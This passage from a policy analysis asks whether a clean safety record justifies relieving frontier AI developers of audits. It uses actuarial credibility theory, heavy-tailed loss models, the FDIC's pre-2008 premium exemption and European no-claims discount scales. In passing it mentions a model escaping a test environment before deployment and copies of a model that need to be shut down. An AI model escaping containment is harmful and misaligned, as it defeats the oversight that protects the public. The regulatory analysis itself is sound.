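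Waymo does not yet report deaths as a separate result, and says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in them. Its total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that minimum assumes no deaths and the national death rate. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. For now, Waymo supports its claims about fatal crashes with other evidence, such as a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

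So even 271 million miles have not settled the question about deaths, the rarest and worst outcome. The record is persuasive about injuries because human drivers would have caused a thousand injury crashes over that distance, but it is weak evidence about deaths because they would have caused about three. If each developer has a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, the expected number in 20 developer-years of frontier AI is 0.2. Five developers would have to operate for 60 years for that number to reach three.

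A looser standard of proof would help a little. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level the bound for 20 developer-years falls from 15% to 3.5% a year, though few people would accept 50% confidence as proof about catastrophes.

### Adding what was known beforehand

The best reply to all this is that engineers already know something about a driverless car before they put it on the road. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem argued that the useful question is how much driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. A frontier developer can likewise say that tests, security reviews and audits gave good reason to think its model safe before the model had a safety record.

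Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors do this calculation without exaggerating. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can defend so much detail. The conservative method, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to self-driving cars, needs much less, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities of this kind that software will run without failure in the future.

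A simplified version shows how much this can help a developer. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a developer's risk is practically zero, and says nothing about how bad the risk might be otherwise. After n clean years, the chance of a catastrophe in the next m years is at most the largest value that this expression takes for any rate λ:

(1 − θ)(e^(−λn) − e^(−λ(n+m))) / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λn))

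The numerator is the chance that the developer is dangerous, goes n years without a catastrophe and then causes one in the next m years. The denominator is the chance of n years without a catastrophe.

| Confidence beforehand that the risk is practically zero | Worst-case chance of a catastrophe in the first year | Worst-case chance in the year after four clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.87% |
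| 99% | 1% | 0.08% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.008% |

Before any record exists, the worst case is that every dangerous developer would cause a catastrophe almost at once. Four years without a catastrophe rule that out. The worst case is then a developer that would cause one every four or five years on average, which is dangerous enough to be likely to cause one soon but not so dangerous that it would almost certainly have caused one already. The clean record cuts the worst-case risk to about a twelfth of what it was, whether the assessor started out 90% or 99.9% confident that the developer was safe. An observer with no prior knowledge of the developer's safety would still put the risk for the next year at 20%.

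Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini turned this into a policy called "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes it. The operator starts with a small deployment, so that little can go wrong while confidence is low. Safe operation raises the worst-case estimate of reliability, which justifies a larger deployment. In the simplified version above, with 90% initial confidence, the worst-case risk of the next stage is 0.37% if it adds a tenth of all the exposure so far, 2.6% if it adds the same amount again, and 7.3% if it adds ten times as much.

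Developers could cite a clean record to argue for faster or wider releases, and the argument is good where risk grows with use. If a model has served 10,000 vetted customers without trouble, that is some evidence that it can safely serve 11,000. The argument is much weaker for dangers that do not depend on the number of customers. Thieves need to steal a model's weights only once, and a model can escape from a test environment before it has any customers.

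How much a clean record can prove also depends on the assessor's initial confidence, and more clean operation cannot always make up for a lack of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a self-driving car example in which an assessor begins 80% confident. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the car's current setting, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Another 1,000 from an earlier setting raise it only to 89.9%, where it levels off.

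An assessor may reasonably be 99% sure that a simple shutdown system has no dangerous faults, but it is hard to see what could justify the same confidence in a general-purpose model that can write software and give advice on biology. Any confidence an assessor has in such a model comes largely from the tests and audits that the developer wants to reduce. If the regulator waives them for the next model, nobody will have the same grounds for confidence in it.

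### When relief pays for itself

AI catastrophes have no benchmark like the human crash rate for self-driving cars, but comparing costs can supply one. Suppose relief saves a developer $50 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Relief pays for itself only if it raises the annual probability of a catastrophe by less than 0.05 percentage points ($50 million divided by $100 billion), which is equivalent to one additional catastrophe every 2,000 years.

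The 15% bound from 20 clean developer-years is 300 times as large as 0.05%. Getting the bound down to 0.05% would take 6,000 clean developer-years. Even then, because the developer built up its record while the duties applied, the record would at best show how risky the developer is with audits. The regulator needs to know how risky it would be without them.

Whether a clean record justifies lifting the duty depends on what share of catastrophes the duty prevents. Suppose a developer's estimated annual risk of catastrophe is 1% with the duty in place. The duty is then worth its $50 million cost if it prevents more than 4.8% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Five clean years lower the risk estimate only to about 0.95%, which raises that threshold to 5.0%.

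Strong prior evidence changes the answer far more than the clean years do. If an assessor can justify 99% confidence that the risk is practically zero, the worst-case risk after four clean years is 0.08%, and the duty has to prevent about 38% of catastrophes to be worth its cost. Many audits would prevent less than that. At 90% confidence, the duty has to prevent only 5.4%. So the case for relief can succeed, but it has to rest mostly on evidence other than the clean years.

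The size of the loss matters just as much. For a catastrophe that costs $1 billion, the bottom of the range that frontier AI laws target, relief is worthwhile if it adds less than 5 percentage points of annual risk. Sixty clean developer-years would show that the total risk is below that level, and five developers could accumulate them in 12 years. For a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, the limit falls to 0.005 percentage points, and developers would need 60,000 clean developer-years to show that the total risk is below it.

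A regulator also could not rely on experience to reveal that relief was doing more harm than good. Suppose relief raised the annual risk from 1% to 1.05%, the break-even amount. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock use to compare crash rates, a regulator would need more than 100,000 developer-years of data for even a 50% chance of detecting the increase.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

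Some people worry that AI could kill everyone. A clean record is limited as evidence about that risk, because everyone alive to check would find one even if AI had had a 50% chance of causing human extinction by now. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. People estimate such risks from how often the events have happened in the past, but they could not find an event in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. The paper concludes that these estimates are systematically too low.

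In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that nobody could discover an extinction in their own past but denies that this biases risk estimates based on the historical record. One reason to agree is that people are more likely to survive a history with little danger than one with a lot, so being alive is some evidence that the danger was low.

The dispute makes little difference to the case for relief. It concerns only the very worst outcomes, since an incident that killed 50 people or did $1 billion of damage would leave plenty of witnesses. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, years without extinction are no evidence that the risk of extinction is low. If Thomas is right, they are ordinary evidence, but four years of it cannot rule out a rate of 0.75 a year.

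A more ordinary version of the problem could affect a relief scheme directly. A developer that caused a catastrophe might go bankrupt or lose its license, and so be unable to apply for relief. Every applicant would then have a clean record, however dangerous the industry was. A regulator can avoid this bias by counting every developer that has ever trained a frontier model, including those that have closed.

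## When a few extreme losses carry most of the risk

A count of catastrophes ignores their size. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic loss can mean $1.1 billion in damage or $1 trillion, and the harm a regulator should expect from a developer depends on the average size of its losses as well as how often they happen. If a few enormous events account for most of that average, a developer's record usually won't include them.

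### The Pareto distribution

Losses have a heavy tail when a few extreme events carry much of the total expected loss. The standard model for this is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^α

The exponent α, which is different from the gamma distribution's α in the credibility formulas, sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A loss twice as large is eight times as rare when α is 3, but only about twice as rare when α is 1.1. The average loss is finite only if α is above 1, in which case it equals αm/(α − 1). The largest events, making up a fraction p of all events, then account for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss. The largest 1% of events therefore account for 5% of the expected loss at α = 3 and 66% at α = 1.1.

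Suppose the smallest loss that counts is $1 million and α is 1.1. The average loss is $11 million, although half of all losses are below $1.9 million. The largest 1% start at about $66 million and average $724 million. A record of 50 losses has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing none of that largest 1%. When it contains none, its losses average about $3.8 million, a third of the true average. So the record usually makes the risk look smaller than it is, even if nobody has hidden anything. Taleb and Sandis (2013) similarly note in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that in this kind of distribution, at α = 1.15, more than 90% of outcomes are better than the true average.

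Losses above any threshold in a Pareto distribution also follow a Pareto distribution with the same α. In this example, losses over $1 billion average $11 billion, although half of them are below $1.9 billion. If relief saves $50 million a year, it breaks even at the average loss when it raises the annual probability of such a loss by 0.45 percentage points. A regulator who used the $1.9 billion median instead would put the break-even increase at about 2.7 percentage points and accept about six times too much added risk.

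### Credibility when the variance is infinite

An actuary needs 1,537 expected claims to give full credibility to a record of how often losses happen. For total losses, the actuary multiplies that number by E(X²)/E(X)², which measures how much the loss size X varies. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an earlier edition of the textbook from Open Actuarial Textbooks, works this out for a variant of the Pareto distribution that starts at zero. The standard is

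3,073 × (α − 1)/(α − 2)

This gives about 6,100 claims at α = 3 and 34,000 at α = 2.1. At α = 2 or below, the variance of the loss sizes is infinite and no number of claims is enough.

That last result is a little misleading, because the formula assumes that total losses roughly follow a bell curve. *On total claim amount for marked Poisson cluster models* (2019) explains that when α is between 1 and 2, totals tend towards a different distribution, which has infinite variance. The observed average still approaches the true one as long as α is above 1, but very slowly. Halving the typical error eventually takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, but about 2,000 times as much when α = 1.1. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) estimates that losses with α = 1.14 require over a billion more observations than losses that follow a bell curve.

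Infinite variance is also a problem for Bühlmann's credibility formula, in which Z, the weight on a party's own average loss, falls as the variance within a risk rises. If that variance is infinite, the best linear estimate sets Z to zero however long the record is, because any other weight would make the expected squared error infinite.

This problem comes from averaging dollar amounts, and a record can be used in other ways. The number of losses and the logarithm of their size both have finite variance. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) uses both to estimate rare, large losses at banks. It applies credibility separately to the frequency of losses and to α, and combines a bank's own data with industry data and expert opinion. In its example, a bank has ten risk categories, each with ten losses over $1 million.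 A category with no very large losses looks thin-tailed on its own data, but the method gives that data a weight of 0.45 and takes the rest from the bank as a whole.

This is a good answer to the claim that heavy tails make records useless, but it does little to help a developer with no losses. The weight given to a party's own estimate of α depends on how many losses it has had, and falls to zero when there are only two. A clean record can provide some evidence of how often a developer will cause a loss, but not of how bad the first one will be.

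### Capping, counting and excess layers

Actuaries more often deal with large losses by capping them, as NCCI does. *Credibility Theory Based on Winsorizing* (2023) belongs to a long line of research on capping; winsorizing means pulling extreme values in to a chosen limit. Capping works very well statistically. In the example with α = 1.1, a $10 million cap reduces the full-credibility standard from infinity to about 2,700 losses.

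But the capped losses then include only 28% of the expected loss, and even a $1 billion cap leaves out 46%. A workers' compensation insurer can accept this because it can charge all employers in a class for the part above the cap, but for a frontier AI regulator, that part is the reason for having the law.

Another remedy is to ignore the size of losses and rate each party on how many it has. This assumes that everyone's losses follow the same size distribution. Suppose two developers each have ten losses a year of at least $1 million, but α is 3 for one and 1.1 for the other. The first developer's losses average $1.5 million and the second's average $11 million. A rating based on frequency would treat the two alike, although the second's expected annual loss is about seven times as large.

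Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, often pay only the part of a loss above some amount, so they can't ignore large losses. Mashitz and Patrik (1989), in *Credibility for Reinsurance Excess Pricing*, therefore calculate separate credibilities for losses above different amounts and link them in one gamma-Poisson model. The table shows why a single credibility is not enough. It assumes a record in which an average developer would have 50 losses, with α = 1.1. It also assumes that developers' true rates differ as much as in the earlier example with a 1% annual risk, so Z is E/(E + 1), where E is the expected number of losses of a given size.

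| Losses counted | Expected number in the record | Share of expected loss they carry | Credibility (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | 50 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Over $10 million | 4 | 79% | 0.80 |
| Over $100 million | 0.3 | 63% | 0.24 |
| Over $1 billion | 0.025 | 50% | 0.02 |

Losses over $1 billion carry half of the expected loss, but the developer's own record of them deserves a weight of only 2%.

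*Uncertainty-Based Credibility*, a paper on pricing reinsurance, proves that credibility is broadly constant across layers if all parties share one distribution of loss sizes. All 50 losses would then count as evidence about the largest ones, and the bottom row of the table would also have a Z of 0.98. A shared distribution is a lot to assume for AI, because a developer that often leaks customer data might be careful with dangerous capabilities, or the reverse. In practice, underwriters use judgment where the data fall short, and *Credibility for Treaty Reinsurance Excess Pricing* (Mashitz and Patrik, 1990) offers a questionnaire for turning that judgment into credibility weights.

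Any weight taken off the party's record goes to the class average, which may be no more reliable. In *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021) consider an actuary who doubts both. Z, the weight on the record, has to be small enough that errors in the record have little effect on the estimate, and large enough that errors in the class average also have little effect. If both sources are poor enough, no value of Z meets both conditions. Baron and colleagues call this outcome "no credibility" and give the example of insurance for a totally new type of event. An AI catastrophe fits that description well. Giving the developer's record no weight would then not make the industry average reliable, and a regulator may have no reliable estimate of the risk.

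### Losses that arrive together

Developers' shared methods, suppliers and attackers weaken their combined record, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose each developer has the same annual rate of catastrophes, and a share s of that rate comes from causes that hit every developer at once, such as an attack that defeats everyone's safeguards. If m developers go n years without a catastrophe, the record is worth

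n × (m − (m − 1)s)

independent developer-years. For five developers with four clean years each, the 15% upper bound from the rule of three holds only if they share no causes. If half of the risk is shared, they have the equivalent of 12 developer-years instead of 20, and the bound rises to 25%. If all of it is shared, they have only 4, and the bound is 75%.

Nobody has measured s for AI. It could be fairly low if developers use different safeguards, or if they learn of an attack on a rival in time to block it themselves.

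Shared causes also make catastrophes cluster, with long clean periods in between, even though the expected number stays the same. An insurer or government that has to cover all five developers could face five catastrophes at once after years of paying for none.

### Deposit insurance before the 2008 crisis

Something similar happened with American banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, pays depositors when a bank fails, using a fund that banks pay premiums into. Under the Deposit Insurance Funds Act of 1996, the FDIC could not charge premiums to a bank with plenty of capital and a high supervisory rating, as long as the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008 financial crisis, reports that at least 90% of banks were exempt at any given time over the next ten years.

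Congress ended the exemption in 2006, and the FDIC began charging every bank in 2007, although many could offset the charge with credits for past payments. No bank had failed in 2005 or 2006, and only three failed in 2007. Then 489 failed between 2008 and 2013, costing the fund about $73 billion, according to the FDIC's *Overview* of the crisis. The fund's balance fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. One bank, IndyMac, accounted for about $12 billion of the losses, a sixth of the total. Taleb and Sandis use IndyMac as their example of a firm whose risks kept growing as long as no losses appeared.

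The parallel with a clean-record discount is imperfect, because the exemption depended on a bank's capital and ratings, not on whether it had caused losses. Capital and ratings should be better evidence than a clean record, since examiners look inside the bank. Even so, the FDIC later found that its pricing method for large banks, which relied on supervisors' ratings and credit ratings, had often been slow to reflect the banks' decline. The condition on the fund's size was more like a clean record for the whole industry, because a fund stays full when few banks fail.

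The banking industry's good years were weak evidence of safety because they had a common cause. Rising house prices had kept mortgage defaults down everywhere, and when prices fell across the country, many banks got into trouble at once. Some institutions with few mortgage assets suffered too, because they dealt with others that had many. The FDIC's history describes financial institutions as "lulled into complacency" by the long stability before the crisis.

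The fund later needed the missing premiums. In a simulation covering 1950 to 2010, the FDIC found that its fund would have stayed positive through both banking crises in that period only if it had held more than 2% of insured deposits before each one. The actual fund held 1.19% in March 2008. At 2% it would have had about $89 billion, more than enough to absorb the $74 billion fall that followed. Instead, the FDIC had to collect money when banks could least afford it. It imposed a special charge of $5.5 billion in a quarter when banks lost $3.7 billion overall, and then made them pay $45.7 billion of future premiums in advance.

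A defender of relief can rightly point out that the system survived. The FDIC kept enough cash to pay depositors, and the fund was positive again by mid-2011. The exemption also covered only premiums, so examiners kept inspecting the banks that paid nothing. But relief from safety duties is more worrying than relief from premiums, because a catastrophe can't be undone, whereas surviving banks could refill the fund afterwards.

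The FDIC still gives relief, but more cautiously. Since the crisis it has aimed for a fund equal to 2% of insured deposits, and it lowers premium rates in steps as the fund grows.

### Whether AI losses have heavy tails

There have been too few large AI losses to estimate α for them directly, so the argument for a heavy tail rests on the kinds of harm involved. Biological and cyber weapons can both spread damage by copying themselves. Most disease outbreaks end after a few cases, but the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 each killed millions. Most malware reaches few machines, but in 2017 NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world.

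Harm that spreads can produce a Pareto distribution by itself. Suppose the damage from an incident doubles every week until defenders stop it, and their chance of stopping it is the same each week. If that chance is one in two, half of the incidents that reach a given size go on to double, so α is 1. If it is seven in eight, only one in eight go on to double, so α is 3. The weight of the tail depends on how fast defenders can contain an incident compared with how fast it grows. An AI system that runs thousands of copies of itself could speed up both growth and containment, so it is unclear whether α would rise or fall.

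Wars have much better data. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates an α of about 0.53 for conflicts with more than 10,000 victims. With an α below 1, the average would be infinite if there were no limit on how many people a war could kill. Given that there is a limit, the book estimates that the true average is three to four times the observed one. It also finds that 96% of these conflicts are smaller than the average. This α may not apply to AI at all, but the war data show that even a long history of events can badly understate their average harm.

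Every real loss has a limit, because no catastrophe can destroy more than the world contains. The variance is therefore finite and Z is above zero, but a distant limit changes little. If losses in the example with α = 1.1 are capped at $1 trillion, the largest 1% still account for 56% of the expected loss, and full credibility requires about 12 million losses. For the war data, the average is still about twice the observed one after the tail is cut off. Only a much lower limit makes a real difference. If losses are capped at $1 billion, the share of the largest 1% falls to 37%.

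The law does set lower limits on what a developer or insurer pays, but these don't reduce the harm to victims. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion can reasonably calculate its premium from capped losses, and might offer a discount on that basis. But if a company with $20 billion in assets causes $100 billion in damage, victims, taxpayers or other insurers bear at least $80 billion of it.

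A developer could also argue that its own systems keep losses small, for example because it can shut down every copy of a model within minutes. If true, that would be a good reason for some relief. But the developer would have to demonstrate the shutdown, because a developer with α = 1.1 and no such limit would probably also have a record of 50 small losses.

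## No-claims discounts and their failures

A regulator that wanted to reward clean records could adapt an existing scheme. Since the early 1960s, European car insurers have used bonus-malus systems, in which a driver pays less after each year without a claim (the bonus) and more after each claim (the malus). Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating using Bonus-Malus* describes these systems as a commercial version of the credibility premium. Drivers get a simple table instead of a formula for Z, the weight given to their own claims record.

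### How the scales work

A bonus-malus system consists of a list of classes with a premium for each, a starting class, and rules for moving between classes, as Lemaire (1998), in *Bonus-Malus Systems*, explains. In France, every car insurer has to use the same scale. The insurer chooses a reference premium and multiplies it by the driver's coefficient, which follows these rules, according to the government's guide for the public, Service-Public's *Bonus-malus in automobile insurance* (2023):

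- A new driver starts at 1.00.
- Each year without an at-fault accident multiplies the coefficient by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.50, which takes 13 years.
- Each at-fault accident multiplies it by 1.25, up to a maximum of 3.50. If the driver was only partly at fault, the multiplier is 1.125.
- A driver who has been at 0.50 for at least three years pays no penalty for the next accident.

A driver at 0.68 who causes an accident goes up to 0.85 and needs four clean years to get back to 0.68.

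In most such systems, next year's class depends only on this year's class and this year's claims, which makes the system a Markov chain. Actuaries use the chances of moving between classes to calculate the long-run share of drivers in each class, which stays the same from one year to the next. Some rules also depend on earlier years. Belgium, for example, let nobody pay more than the standard premium after four claim-free years in a row. Lemaire handled this by making the number of recent claim-free years part of the class, which increased the number of classes from 23 to 35.

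### A three-step ladder

A smaller scale makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a policyholder pays 100 in the first year, 80 after one clean year, and 60 after two or more. Any claim returns the policyholder to 100. If q is the chance of a claim in any year, then in the long run:

- A share q of policyholders claimed last year and pay 100.
- A share q(1 − q) claimed the year before last but not last year, and pay 80.
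- The remaining (1 − q)² pay 60.

Adding these up gives a long-run average premium of 60 + 60q − 20q².

| Chance of a claim each year | Share in the best class | Average premium | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 71.2 | 0.146 |
| 10% | 81% | 65.8 | 0.085 |
| 1% | 98% | 60.6 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 60.1 | 0.001 |

The top two rows are in the range of ordinary drivers. The bottom two are closer to what a frontier developer might face if the only "claim" is a catastrophic loss. A developer with a 1% annual risk is ten times as dangerous as one with a 0.1% risk, but its average premium is less than 1% higher.

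The last column of the table shows efficiency, a measure the Helsinki actuary Loimaranta introduced in *Some Asymptotic Properties of Bonus Systems* (1972). It is the percentage change in the average premium divided by the percentage change in the claim rate that caused it. In an ideal system it is 1, so a driver who is 10% riskier pays 10% more. On the ladder, a developer whose annual risk rises by 10%, from 1% to 1.1%, pays only 0.1% more.

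Loimaranta proved that the efficiency of any no-claims discount system approaches zero as claims become rarer, unless the long-run premium for someone who never claims is also zero. When claims are very rare, almost everyone is in the best class almost all the time, so the average premium is close to the best-class premium whatever the risk.

A steeper scale would raise the efficiency. For an efficiency of 0.5 at a 1% risk, a claim on the ladder would have to cost about 6,000 in extra premiums, or a hundred years of payments at the best rate. At a 0.1% risk, it would have to cost about 60,000. Loimaranta objected to steep scales because premiums would vary so much from year to year that policyholders would lose much of the security they buy insurance for. A developer that had just caused a catastrophe might also be unable to pay the higher premiums.

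### Everyone ends up in the best class

Crowding in the best class has caused trouble even for car insurers, who see far more claims. Lemaire calculated that under Brazil's seven-class scale, 89% of drivers with a 10% annual claim rate would eventually be in the best class. The average premium for all drivers with that claim rate would be 65.65, just above the minimum of 65.

Belgium's 1971 scale moved a driver up two classes after a first claim and down one after a clean year. It suited a country where drivers averaged one claim every three years, but claims became much rarer after the 1974 oil shock. Lemaire and Zi report in *A Comparative Analysis of 30 Bonus-Malus Systems* that by 1983, over 75% of policyholders were in the three lowest classes and less than 1% paid more than the standard premium. One company gave 713 million francs in discounts that year and collected 3 million in surcharges.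 In 1992, Belgium adopted a new scale that doubled the penalty for a first claim to four classes.

The French finance ministry did a similar calculation in 1996 when it answered *Question écrite n° 39014*, in which a member of the Assemblée nationale complained that the 25% penalty was unfair to drivers. The ministry replied that about one driver in twelve had a claim each year, so there were eleven 5% discounts for every 25% penalty. The penalty would have to be about 55% to balance them. By the same arithmetic, a developer with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would have 99 clean years for every catastrophe, and the penalty would have to be 495%. If the penalty stayed at 25%, the discount for each clean year could be only about 0.25%.

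In *Financially Balanced Bonus-Malus System*, Coene and Doray (1996) also blame the imbalance on mild penalties for bad drivers, and design three hypothetical systems that stay in balance. But Lemaire thought the penalties Belgium needed, eight or nine classes per claim, would be commercially impossible.

Insurers can make up the lost income by raising the base premium. The discounted price then becomes the normal price, which Lemaire says somewhat defeats the purpose. *No Claim Discount or Bonus/Malus Systems in Europe*, a comparison of six systems, found that in some markets the discounts were more of a marketing tool than a way to set premiums. A safety regulator would find it harder to compensate. If nearly every developer qualifies for fewer audits, the regulator has in effect lowered the standard for the whole industry. To offset that, it would have to start with stricter duties than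 it wants, expecting to excuse almost everyone.

Crowding also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A new policyholder on the ladder pays 100, which is 65% more than the average of 60.6 at a 1% risk. Lemaire and Zi calculated first-year surcharges of 78% in France and 213% in Germany for a driver with a 10% claim rate. New drivers tend to have more accidents, so some of the surcharge may be fair. But a careful new AI company with a 0.1% risk would pay 100 in its first year, while an established rival with a 1% risk would probably be paying 60.

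### Large losses, slow responses and fresh starts

Most scales count claims and ignore their cost. In 2014 a Paris deputy, Jean-François Lamour, asked in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 55291* why a French driver who caused minor damage got the same 25% penalty as one who caused a serious accident. The finance ministry answered that the number of accidents a driver has caused predicts future accidents, but the cost of past accidents is not systematically related to the cost of later ones. Because the penalty was meant to reflect the driver's risk, the ministry saw no reason to vary it with the damage.

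That is a sensible defence for cars, though not every system ignores the severity of a claim. Lemaire found that South Korea was the only country whose rules still considered it, after Japan had dropped its double penalty for injuries. A later design, in *Bonus-malus systems with different claim types and varying deductibles* (2017), treats small and large claims differently and makes some policyholders pay part of their next loss. For AI, a scale that only counted incidents would penalise a small data leak as heavily as a $10 billion catastrophe. The French defence may not apply to AI, because a developer has some control over the size of its losses, for example through how quickly it can shut down a model.

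Scales can also take decades to sort drivers. Lemaire measured the gap between each scale's distribution of drivers and its long-run distribution. On Belgium's new scale, more than a fifth of the original gap would remain after 30 years. No country had kept a scale that long without redesigning it.

Shorter scales settle faster. Taiwan's takes three years, and the three-step ladder takes two. But even a short scale doesn't adjust to a change in risk until there is a claim. If a motorist's annual risk doubles from 10% to 20%, the next claim comes after five years on average. If a developer's annual risk rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the average wait is 100 years, and the developer gets the full discount until then.

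Policyholders can sometimes escape a bad record by switching insurers. France prevents this by automatically transferring a driver's coefficient to the new insurer, and the old insurer also issues a statement listing five years of at-fault claims. Lemaire describes a similar certificate for drivers who switch. But Lemaire and Zi noted that insurers in Norway seemed to tolerate drivers who evaded their surcharges.

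Companies have more ways to escape a bad record than motorists do. A developer that has just had a loss could train its next model in a new subsidiary with no record. It could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary from the start, so that any loss would go on the subsidiary's record and the parent would keep its discount. Or it could merge with a company that has a clean record, if the rules let the merged company keep the better of the two records.

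Under the three-step ladder, a company gains little by using a new subsidiary to escape its record, because a newcomer pays the same 100 as someone who has just made a claim. The French scale is more vulnerable, since a newcomer starts at 1.00 while a driver with an accident in the first year goes to 1.25. A regulator can block both uses of subsidiaries by keeping one record for the whole corporate group. Mergers are harder to handle, because counting both companies' losses would stop a bad record from disappearing but might also discourage a careful company from taking over a careless one and improving it.

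### Bonus hunger

A discount for claim-free years gives policyholders a reason not to report losses. On the ladder, a policyholder in the best class who makes a claim pays 100 the next year and 80 the year after, instead of 60 each year. The claim adds 40 + 20 = 60 to later premiums, so a policyholder with a loss of 50 saves 10 by paying for it and not reporting it. For someone in the first year, a claim adds 40, because they pay 100 and then 80 instead of 80 and then 60, so they save money by not reporting losses below 40.

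Policyholders sometimes leave small losses unreported to keep their discount, which actuaries call bonus hunger. A "claim-free" policyholder may therefore still have had losses, as *To report or not to report* (Enzi and Thonhauser, 2026) points out. *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models drivers who report a loss only if it exceeds a threshold. The best threshold equals the extra future cost a driver expects from reporting. The model has two insurers, and a driver's class carries over from one to the other. The best threshold is the same with either insurer, so competition does not eliminate bonus hunger in this model, even though drivers cannot escape their records by switching.

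Lemaire and Zi calculated efficiency and the best reporting threshold for 30 systems, assuming a claim rate of 10%. The table gives some of their results.

| System | Efficiency | Average loss below which it pays not to report, as a share of the average premium |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, from 1990 | 0.449 | 186% |
| Netherlands | 0.275 | 168% |
| France | 0.200 | 73% |
| Belgium, from 1992 | 0.195 | 87% |
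| Taiwan | 0.136 | 316% |
| Belgium, before 1992 | 0.024 | 37% |
| Italy, before 1991 | 0.001 | 0.6% |

Across all 30 systems, those that respond more to risk usually also give drivers more reason to hide losses (the correlation is 0.69). Both effects come from the size of the penalty, so it is hard to get one without the other. This trade-off is much worse when losses are rare. To reach an efficiency of 0.5 at a 1% risk, a ladder needs a penalty of 6,000, and policyholders would gain by hiding any smaller loss.

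A discount system can also create strong bonus hunger while achieving little efficiency. In Taiwan, a single claim wiped out every discount a driver had earned. That system had the highest reporting threshold of the 30 systems, but its efficiency was only 0.136. A rule that ended a developer's regulatory relief after any recorded incident would work in much the same way.

Bonus hunger, the tendency of drivers to pay for accidents themselves to keep their premiums down, is often strongest just before a reward. Under Belgium's new scale, a driver in class 18 who had an accident last year should pay for losses of up to 2.9 times the average premium rather than claim. If the driver instead has three clean years and needs one more to return to the standard premium, the threshold is 4.6 times. If regulators granted relief after five clean years, a developer would have the most to gain from hiding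 an incident near the end of the fifth.

These are calculations of what drivers should do to save money, and there are fewer estimates of what they actually do. In China, where every insurer sells the same standard motor liability contract, one estimate is that drivers file no claim for about 24% of accidents. Those accidents account for only 2.5% to 5.9% of total losses, so drivers are mostly hiding small accidents.

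Car insurers can benefit from bonus hunger, where drivers pay for small claims themselves to keep their discounts. Lemaire compares moderate bonus hunger to a small deductible that saves on paperwork, and worries about hit-and-run driving only when the penalty is very large. Germany let drivers avoid the penalty by repaying the insurer for a claim, and insurers had to tell them about this option for claims up to 1,000 marks. Unreported incidents would be a bigger problem for a regulator of AI developers, because small incidents may be most of the evidence it has.

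### Why the discounts still work for motorists

Even so, no-claims discounts do sort drivers by risk. Lemaire's review found that past claims predict future ones better than a driver's age, car or home district does, and in the Canadian data, drivers with clean records also went on to claim less. On the three-step ladder, a driver with a 20% claim rate pays 8% more than one with a 10% rate. That is much less than the difference in risk, but insurers can also use other information to set premiums, such as the driver's age and the type of car.

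The discounts may also encourage careful driving, and the French ministry gave road safety as one of its reasons for keeping the scale. The French and Dutch studies disagree on whether drivers respond to the incentive, but *Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Shi, Zhang and Boucher) found support for a response in the cost of Canadian drivers' claims. However, a fall in claims does not prove that drivers are taking more care. Experience rating gives them a reason both to avoid accidents and to hide them, and both reduce the number of claims (Robinson and Zheng, 2010, *Moral hazard, insurance claims, and repeated insurance contracts*). The Dutch study, *Better Safe than Sorry?*, looked at the size of claims as well as their timing, which can help separate the two because drivers who hide losses will usually hide the small ones.

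Much of this success depends on how common car accidents are. A motorist with a 10% annual claim rate can expect about six claims in 60 years of driving, which is enough for a scale to help insurers tell safer drivers from riskier ones. Catastrophes are far too rare for that. Car insurers can also tolerate a scale that ignores the size of claims, because they spread the cost of the occasional huge accident over millions of policies. No similar pool exists for frontier developers. A developer could also keep its own record clean by moving dangerous work to a subsidiary, which a motorist can't do.

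A developer could reply that the ladder should count lesser incidents, which happen more often than catastrophes. If one developer had a 50% chance of an incident each year and another had a 5% chance, their long-run premiums would be 85 and 63, so the riskier developer would pay 35% more. This would usefully distinguish the two, provided both reported their incidents, including those nobody else knew about.

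## When relief rewards silence about incidents

The argument for relief starts from the premise that the safety record shows what happened. Incidents that only the developer knows about appear in the record only if the developer reports them.

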